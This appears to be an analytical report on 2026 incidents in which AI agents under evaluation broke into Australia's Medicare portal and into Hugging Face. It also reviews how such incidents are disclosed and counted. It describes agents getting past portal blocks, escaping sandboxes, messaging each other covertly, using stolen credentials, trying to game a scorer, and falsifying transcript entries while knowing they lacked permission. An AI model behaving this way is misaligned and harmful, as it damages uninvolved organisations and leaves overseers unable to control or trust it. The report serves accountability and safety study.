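Most public information about the task comes from OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the apology. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The incident therefore occurred during testing rather than ordinary use. The company gave the model many research questions to teach it to find and interpret public information. One was how much the government spent per person on medicines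 for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

The task was research, but the agent ran commands over many steps, as a coding agent does. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, drew from documents tabled in parliament. The agent then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate figures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent and that the agent found a way around the blocks. OpenAI writes only that the model had trouble finding the figures and took actions the company had not authorised.

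By OpenAI's account, the agent got past the public part of the service, ran commands, read internal files and source code, retrieved aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records, and the government has said it believes the same, but nobody independent has confirmed this.

In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI said the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI listed credentials in its apology among the things the model had retrieved. The review may have found more in the meantime, or the two texts may use "credentials" differently. Either way, an agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to replace its passwords and keys.

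### Did the portal let the agent in?

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises an early analysis by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that made the event look less like a break-in. The Record examined archived versions of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had opened it to guests, and that its own pages requested statistics without a login. The agent might have just followed the site's directions. The files the agent wrote might have been chart images, which the portal had generated with every chart request since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was unclear whether the event would count as a hack.

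The Record published this before OpenAI apologised, and guest access does not easily explain the commands or the source code in that later account. OpenAI's email also described a small test file that the model created and read back, which does not sound like a chart. OpenAI had little reason to make its model's conduct look worse than it was. On 15 September, Services Australia's security team confirmed that the vulnerability existed.

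The agent therefore probably went beyond what the portal offered its guests. But the agency's check showed only that the agent could have got in that way. A log of the agent's requests would show whether it did. Bot Mutiny reported in early October, citing The Record, that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

### Eighty-three days

Albanese and OpenAI date the access to 18 June, while Information Age puts it at about 4 or 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June. Both dates can be right because it was still 18 June in the United States. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's timeline and Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny.

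| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
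| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by about this date | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched its earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare session. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. No one had acted on any alarm from Services Australia's monitoring. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

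Apparently nobody knew for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for about 29 days without telling the agency. This delay was the clearest failure in the sequence, because the company had the evidence and only needed to send a message. It eventually wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

The government also lost time. Its officials took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. OpenAI, the only party known to have a record of the session, had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but Services Australia waited 12 days to ask it for details.

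### The hearing and the review

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before parliament's joint select committee on AI on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes a further explanation, that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for technical contacts, which accounts for the choice of inbox.

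Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. This admission concerns Australia's monitoring as much as OpenAI's conduct. It also means nobody can count similar intrusions by companies that did not search their records or did not disclose what they found.

Searching for intrusions afterwards is expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data using about 7,000 dedicated processors, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review went back to November 2025. Monitoring runs as they happen seems to be much faster. Kwon said OpenAI now did this and had told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

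The public has learned less from the government's "rapid review" than from the hearing. On 10 November, Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but the government published neither the findings nor the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The emails and text messages tabled on 23 November cover who told whom, not what the review's investigators learned from the portal.

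HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states as fact that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that the access was lawful.

Both OpenAI and Services Australia could have done more to prevent the incident. OpenAI let an experimental model with fewer safeguards use the live internet and did not watch it closely enough to notice what it did. It has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Services Australia was running an old portal with a flaw that its staff could confirm within days once they knew to look. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected government site.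 Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sound, but OpenAI had the stronger duty to keep its agent out because Services Australia never agreed to take part in its training.

### Who decides whether an outsider hears about it

OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian agencies. When the government announced the incident, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said these interactions appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI's apology a few days later described activity that went further. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey results. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool returned internal settings and logs to a model. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics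 that appear to have been public, but also tried unsuccessfully to bypass access controls.

The Institute did not hear from OpenAI until 24 September, two weeks after Services Australia did. OpenAI said the activity had not met its disclosure thresholds because the access seemed consistent with public access. Bot Mutiny points out that the company does not otherwise define those thresholds. OpenAI's reasoning fits the downloads but not the attempts to get past the controls. A security team would want to know about failed attempts too, since a different agent might succeed. Under this arrangement, the agent's operator decides which of the agent's failures the target hears about.

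### Tests that reached real companies

Developers also test how well their models can hack by instructing an agent to break into practice targets. If the test is badly built, the agent may enter a real company's systems without disobeying anyone.

bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions that Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The report describes this as the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's cases may have started earlier. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A malicious package that one of them, Mythos 5, put on PyPI, a public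 library of Python software, ran on 15 systems.

If the earliest breach took place in April, about three months or more passed before the public heard of it. That delay does not show when Anthropic first knew. A company needs better monitoring if it took three months to discover a breach, but a different disclosure policy if it discovered the breach within a day and waited three months to disclose it.

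The word "misconfigured" suggests that whoever set up the test was at fault. Developers sometimes hire outside firms for this work, and then each party controls some of the means of preventing a breach. A contractor that builds the practice network can close its routes to the internet. The developer decides which model to supply and which safeguards to switch off, and it can monitor the model's tool calls as they pass through its servers. If each assumes that the other has checked the network, it may go unchecked. An inquiry would need the test's network settings, the agreement on who was to verify them, and a record of when each party could first see traffic leaving the test. A company that finds a strange package on its computers has no reason to care which firm failed to check the network, and it has none of this evidence.

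### From an account or an address to an operator

The details in OpenAI's apology indicate what the Australian agencies would probably have found if they had looked in their own logs.

| Affected party | What it could probably see | Why that does not identify the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Health and Welfare | Addresses of outside browsing and download services | The services were fetching pages for somebody else |
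| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | A credential that its public tool gives to visitors' browsers | Ordinary visitors' requests carry it too |
| Victorian Department of Health | Its reporting system's own access key | Anyone who found the exposed key could use it |
| Matplotlib | A GitHub account and a blog | Neither named a person |

In each case, someone other than the affected party held the records that linked the agent to an operator. The Institute would have had to ask the browsing service who had ordered the pages, then ask that customer which session had placed the order. This would have worked only if both had kept the data. In the Australian cases, a single company held the full sessions, so the search would have ended there. In the matplotlib case, the search would have had to cover GitHub, the operator's own machine and several model providers.

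An outsider's log is still useful to keep, even if it doesn't identify anyone. It records the time of each request and the page involved, which a developer can use to search its transcripts. Without these details, the developer has to guess what to look for. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to the country's government systems. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the company whose conduct is in question, and a search can only find sessions that the company still has.

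Outside researchers can sometimes link agents to their operator. Bot Mutiny reports that groups of agents probed the Institute and two American sites in May and June, and that Transluce, a nonprofit lab, later linked them to OpenAI. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases in its own review. It is not settled whether the Medicare session was part of the same activity. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source. An identifier sent with each request would make tracing quicker, if the operator left it on.

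Even an outsider who correctly names the company would not know the agent's purpose. From the portal's side, the session of 19 June would have looked like a foreign party running commands on a government health system and reading its source code. An analyst who saw only that might reasonably have suspected espionage. Only OpenAI's records showed that the agent was trying to find out how much Victorians' skin medicines cost.

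## Three reconstructions of the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation at OpenAI, which had set their tasks and run them without some of the safeguards its products carry. The case is therefore poor evidence of how coding agents behave in ordinary use. It is useful because readers can compare three published reconstructions of the intrusion, whereas in the PocketOS case they could check a user's story only against a hosting company's answer. The first is by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The second is by OpenAI, which was the agents' developer, tool vendor and operator. The third is by three outside researchers who had studied the agents' transcripts on OpenAI's premises.

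### The test and the break-in

ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises for AI agents. Each exercise names a flaw in a program, and the agent passes by using that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses the exercises to measure how well a model can hack before deciding what safeguards the model needs. On 7 July, OpenAI began assigning the exercises to tens of thousands of agents.

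OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents all fetched software packages from one internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another there. They also reached the internet through the store and found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's production servers.

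*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab.

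| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its research network, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, another alert leads OpenAI to discover that agents have taken control of the package store |
| 9–13 July | The intrusion takes place, by Hugging Face's dating |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
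| 19 July | OpenAI detects agents acting against its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face establish that they are investigating the same agents |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's account starts two days earlier. Both can be right, because Hugging Face counts from the first action it recovered, and the agents seem to have spent the first two days getting into other people's systems and looking for a way into Hugging Face's.

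### How the companies made the link

When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it knew that an AI agent system had carried it out but not which model the system used. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose user had bypassed its safeguards, or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. It did not mention that a developer might have lost control of its own test.

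The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July, while OpenAI dates it to 17 July. By either date, OpenAI had received two alerts about its own agents but apparently had not connected them with the news.

The 19 July alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in a stranger's account at an outside storage service. It asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account in its own investigation.

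Neither company could easily have made this link alone. An address in an intruder's traffic may belong to another victim, so OpenAI's address did not prove that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. OpenAI had agents with stolen credentials but could not see where the intruder had used them. It is unclear from OpenAI's account when Hugging Face first noticed the address. If Hugging Face had noticed it by the time OpenAI asked about its data, the two companies could have shared what they knew that day and identified the source about three days sooner, before the agents' most serious attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

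### What each investigation had to work with

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | About 17,600 actions from agents' logs on a third party's sandbox, matched with its own platform logs | Its infrastructure records, security alerts, and transcripts of training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board |
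| Outside contribution | Forensic specialists | CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Best evidence of | What reached Hugging Face's systems | How the agents got out, and what OpenAI knew beforehand | What the agents were trying to do, and how they worked together |
| Main weakness | No view of the agents' reasoning | The company was examining its own conduct | OpenAI supplied the data and set the limits |

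Hugging Face's evidence depended partly on luck. Before attacking, the agents had taken over a sandbox that somebody was renting from the cloud company Modal and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the logs the agents had left there. Its full timeline, which the security software company Elastic dates to 27 July, is based mainly on those logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Hugging Face's summary, which groups the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. If the agents had wiped the sandbox, Hugging Face would have had to rely largely on its own platform logs.

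The sandbox logs are weaker evidence than an ordinary audit log because the agents had full control of the machine where Hugging Face found the logs, and could have changed or deleted entries. Hugging Face therefore did well to match the logged actions with records from its own servers, which had received many of the commands.

The sandbox also involved another party that had not agreed to take part. Willison quotes Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, who told Reuters that a customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code, and that nobody had broken into Modal's own platform. OpenAI agrees that the service required no login, but adds that its model exploited the application to get full control inside it. By leaving the service open, the customer made the agents' work easier but did not invite anyone to launch an attack from it.

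OpenAI, which could observe the agents from its own side, reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's summary says the only customer content it found the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the hacking exercises. These findings are compatible because OpenAI counted servers and code repositories, while Hugging Face counted customer datasets.

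CrowdStrike's role gives OpenAI's account some support, but less than a separate report would. OpenAI says that it engaged outside advisers to validate key findings, and that CrowdStrike was among the experts assisting its lawyers. Readers must rely on OpenAI's description of what those advisers validated. Wijk and colleagues provide a different kind of check because they published under their own names and described what they could not verify.

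### A transcript collection that was mostly missing

Wijk and colleagues began with only about 80 transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. During the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts, bringing the total to roughly 285. OpenAI had selected the additional transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the collection might have looked sufficient.

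To find out how much of the attack was missing from the transcripts, the researchers took messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts covered most of the attack, the search should usually succeed. Of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face, the researchers traced three, and OpenAI later traced six.

A sample of 15 gives only a rough estimate. If the true share were 30%, about nine in ten such samples would contain between two and seven traceable messages. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The search had missed some messages, so the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

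On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simpler search for any agent that used the main board. These transcripts overlapped with the earlier set and brought the total to about 1,300. This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the collection and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest had disappeared when sandboxes reset, and some transcripts seemed to end too early.

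The test cannot detect an agent that joined the attack without using the main board. OpenAI's search would have left that agent out of the collection, and the sampling, which started from the board's messages, would not have revealed the omission. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also communicated elsewhere, such as through an outside file service, but they estimate that this was a small part of the total.

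The extra transcripts changed the totals and also revealed that agents had succeeded in altering some of the records. The researchers learned this only during their third visit; an earlier search for deception had missed it. They had been prepared to publish after the second visit with a warning about missing data, but that report would have treated the altered records as sound.

### Reconstructed times and altered entries

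The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions, so nobody could match those actions directly with a platform's log. OpenAI told the researchers it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, but it retrieved exact ones for 20 actions so they could test their estimates.

The researchers looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in the result of a command, and spread the other actions evenly between those moments. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ at position *a* in its transcript and *t*₂ at position *b*, they placed the action at position *i* at

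*t*(*i*) = *t*₁ + (*i* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

If the agent saw 10:00 at position 100 and 12:00 at position 200, the formula puts position 150 at 11:00, even if the agent spent most of the two hours waiting for one slow command. Wijk and colleagues report that the estimates were quite accurate in most of their tests, but the estimates can still put two agents' actions in the wrong order when the actions happened close together. The researchers think this or a similar error explains why one alteration seemed to come before the message board existed.

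This uncertainty has little effect on the overall sequence, since the attack built up over hours, but it matters more for claims that one agent's message caused another to act. Hugging Face's platform logs could have provided independent times for the actions that reached its servers.

The altered entries are a more fundamental problem, because even a recorded tool call in them does not reliably show what the agent did. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that an agent deliberately falsified.

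Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, and no case in which an agent had hidden a large part of its work. They could not rule out subtler changes to the record. The reasoning traces suggest that the agents wanted to deceive the program that scored the exercises and rarely thought about deceiving people, but an altered record misleads a human investigator whatever the motive.

OpenAI acknowledges attempts to tamper with records but says that none it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different copy of the logs. OpenAI could settle this by comparing the 96 transcripts with whatever its monitors received for the same runs. Until it does, the researchers' finding deserves more weight because they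 give a count and describe specific examples.

Agents may have altered the message board too. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages. The researchers found only failed attempts to do this, but they had no transcripts from the final days before the copy.

### An analyst related to the suspects

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they used AI agents to search, classify and summarise them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

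Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes by the analysts. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages of findings, often without highlighting the important ones, which made it harder for the researchers to check the work.

A more worrying error concerned an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the board had approved it. Neither analyst clearly lied, but both tended to see the event from the intruder's side.

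The researchers could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no instance of it. Their counts of agents' motives and attitudes therefore deserve less trust than quotations or messages they read themselves. That includes the figure of 700 attackers, which came from an AI classifier, though even a fairly large error would not change the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part.

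Hugging Face had also relied on AI analysis, but used a model from another developer. It first tried commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues met similar refusals from Sol until OpenAI turned off the relevant safeguards for them. Running an unrelated downloadable model on OpenAI's premises might have reduced the doubt about Sol without sending confidential transcripts elsewhere.

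### What the agents were after

In the summary that Schneier reprinted, Hugging Face writes that it believed the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises, a sensible inference from the datasets the agents had opened. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers.

Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion from the reasoning traces. By the time of the attack, agents on the board had found a way to work out the flags without solving the exercises. They did not expect this to be enough, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained without solving the exercise. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

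The researchers had an AI analyst examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. These results suggest that keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack. They do not show that Hugging Face was wrong about every agent, because the two motives overlap and the researchers had little time to check the labels.

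OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore unnecessary even as a way to cheat.

The transcripts also show that agents often recognised that they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Fortune had concluded otherwise from Hugging Face's account, saying that the AI had not known it was hacking and might not have regarded the work as cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the account at Hugging Face, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. He was describing its commands, and he may well have been right about its caution.

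Recognizing this seldom stopped the agents. One called the activity malicious and declined to join. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none that did. Reasoning traces can be incomplete, but these are evidence against the claim that the agents simply mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise.

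### On whose authority?

OpenAI gave the agents their exercises, with instructions to use only the specified flaw. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, but once they found the message board, agents began to assign one another work. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. One agent asked on the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected.

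This division of work makes it hard to say which agent was responsible for a particular step. One agent found the credentials, another got commands running on Hugging Face's servers, and others handed out tasks. The distinction would matter if different people had been running the agents. But OpenAI ran all of them, so it was answerable for their conduct however they had divided the work, in the sense that it had started them and could stop them.

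OpenAI's training may also have made the arrangement more likely. The company had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and later found that some had learned during training to improvise other channels. It also found cases in which training had rewarded a model for probing systems outside its task. These findings concern OpenAI as developer rather than as operator, because a company that used somebody else's model for such a test could have secured the network but not changed what the model had learned to do.

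The exercises themselves contributed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. Hugging Face notes that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation. They may have written some broken exercises, but OpenAI decided where agents would attempt them and for how long.

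### The warnings before 9 July

OpenAI's report contains the most important evidence on prevention, much of it unflattering to the company. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. The board and the internet route remained available while OpenAI trained the research model that later led the attack, and the delay in closing them may have let the model practise exploiting them.

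On 27 June, responders investigated the scanning alert and traced it to ExploitGym. They recognised that agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Scanning a network could have looked like normal work in a test of hacking ability, but using the store to communicate and move around should have been harder to dismiss.

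The alert of 5 July led to a stronger response. OpenAI found that agents had given themselves administrator access to the package store. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked credentials, fixed the weakness it knew about, and told JFrog, which makes the store's software. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July with a new copy of the store. Agents were communicating through it by the following afternoon, and they found other weaknesses that let them reach the internet.

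According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance at the time. Yet the people who responded on 27 June had identified such a board eight days before the second alert. Either the information did not reach those leaders, or it did not make the danger clear to them. The on-call notes and messages from that week would show which. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

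Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, which began in a different run and used a weakness that OpenAI had not yet discovered. But it would have given the company a reason to ask why agents in separate sandboxes could communicate at all. Fixing that problem would have helped against any new weakness, whereas the repairs in early July dealt mainly with routes that agents had already used.

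OpenAI also argues that its product safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by more than 99% when OpenAI used the harness and general instructions from its coding product. This suggests customers' agents would be less likely to do the same. It also weakens any claim that the company could not have reduced the danger. OpenAI had left safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, which is a reasonable purpose, but the test then needed stronger barriers around it to compensate.

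Hugging Face could have made the attack harder. Its systems processed datasets that outsiders had uploaded, and two flaws let a malicious dataset make a server disclose files or run commands. Hugging Face closed both flaws and changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so the new alerts suggest that weekend cover was weak. OpenAI still had the stronger duty, because it chose to run hacking tests and had received several warnings that the agents were getting out.

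Most of the agents on the board, including all those coordinating the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs that stopped on 12 July, but they did not learn what it was. OpenAI's scheduling records would presumably show whether a person intervened, a system failed, or the runs reached a limit. Without that information, it is hard to know how much further the attack would have gone before Hugging Face acted.

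Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main American law against hacking, but a detailed record of an intrusion is not enough to determine how that law applies.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received, what they had done, how they had reasoned, whether they had concealed anything, whether they had worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the exercises had contributed. The questions all concern the agents or the test, not what OpenAI's staff knew or should have done.

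The agreement specifically excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans for repair. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents had attacked other targets for other reasons. A day before the investigation began, METR had published a proposal that recommended examining three questions the final scope did not cover: whether such an incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen, and whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

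Within that scope, the researchers had substantial access. OpenAI let them read reasoning traces that outsiders almost never see, answered their questions, and invited them back twice when their data was inadequate. But they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to that model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.

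OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from reasoning traces, while the private version had more than 100, so the researchers paraphrased others. It also withheld some numbers and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers cannot compare the two versions to check it.

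Critics found these terms hard to reconcile with the word "independent". One reader suspected OpenAI of trying to cover up as much as possible, particularly about the research model. Even if OpenAI was not trying to hide anything, it chose the period, held all the data, approved the wording of redactions and commented on the report's tone and emphasis. METR also needs companies to keep giving it access, so it could lose future work if it published a harsh report.

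METR refused payment for the investigation, as is its usual policy, but accepted credits for OpenAI's models. The researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. That is a large sum, but it is less troubling than a fee of the same size because they used the credits to analyse OpenAI's own transcripts. METR's need for future access seems a more serious source of pressure.

The researchers acknowledge that pressure. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They admit that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their factual claims and conclusions. They also argue that OpenAI's willingness to share data during a live investigation sets a good precedent.

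Their findings give some support to this defence. They found altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and they reported that the early transcript collection covered less than a third of the relevant activity. A report written to please the company could have left out both. Their warm praise for OpenAI's cooperation is easier to discount, because they acknowledge having a reason to encourage such cooperation.

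The choice of questions did more to limit what the report could establish about responsibility. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates OpenAI had set for the investigation, and the researchers were on its premises for six days. But their remit did not include asking why the on-call staff had let the test continue, so the only public account of that decision is OpenAI's.

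## Incident counts, surveys and controlled tests

Wijk and colleagues could estimate how many agents attacked Hugging Face because one company held the transcripts. It is harder to find out how often coding agents cause harm in ordinary use, since that requires both the number of sessions that ended in harm and the total number of sessions. Incident databases, issue trackers and surveys give partial counts of the harmful sessions. Only developers and tool vendors could supply the total.

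### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both draw mainly on news articles. The AI Incident Database groups articles about one event under a numbered incident. The OECD's monitor uses AI to write a summary of each entry and a reason for including it. Both are useful for finding cases, but *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that such catalogues collect and label reports without testing them.

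The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, names the company, the model and Cursor, and classifies the harm as economic and reputational. It leaves out Railway, the token, and whether anyone had to approve the command, so readers cannot use it to work out who might have prevented the loss. According to the summary, the agent deleted all the backups, but Railway recovered the data. The summary's "30-hour outage" may come from Crane's remark that more than 30 hours had passed when he wrote his post. The monitor lists the case under real estate, presumably because PocketOS serves rental businesses, though most of them rent out cars.

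Some entries in the monitor record surveys or research rather than individual events. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Increases Engineer Workload and Software Defects in Japan* (2026) records a survey of 322 engineers, of whom 78.6% had experienced bugs or defects caused by AI-written code. Its *AI-Generated Code Accelerates Cybersecurity Risks as Firms Ship Vulnerable Software* (2026) records research by Checkmarx, a security company. A count of entries therefore includes one deleted database and the problems of about 250 surveyed engineers as one entry each.

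Wang and colleagues checked the accuracy of 253 public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. They compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's post-incident report or the victim's own account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76, nearly a third of the total, after correcting a detail, usually a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a headline that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster investigated and attributed to human error.

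Even a perfectly accurate database could not show whether agents were becoming more dangerous. The number of entries in a month depends roughly on three things multiplied together:

entries = *N* × *h* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of agent sessions, *h* is the share that cause harm, and *c* is the chance that a harmful session becomes public and enters the database. If *N* triples while *h* halves, the count rises by 50% although agents have become safer. Such growth in *N* is realistic, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The value of *c* is even less stable. For example, the two deletions at Railway received very different amounts of publicity.

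### Failures that users reported to developers

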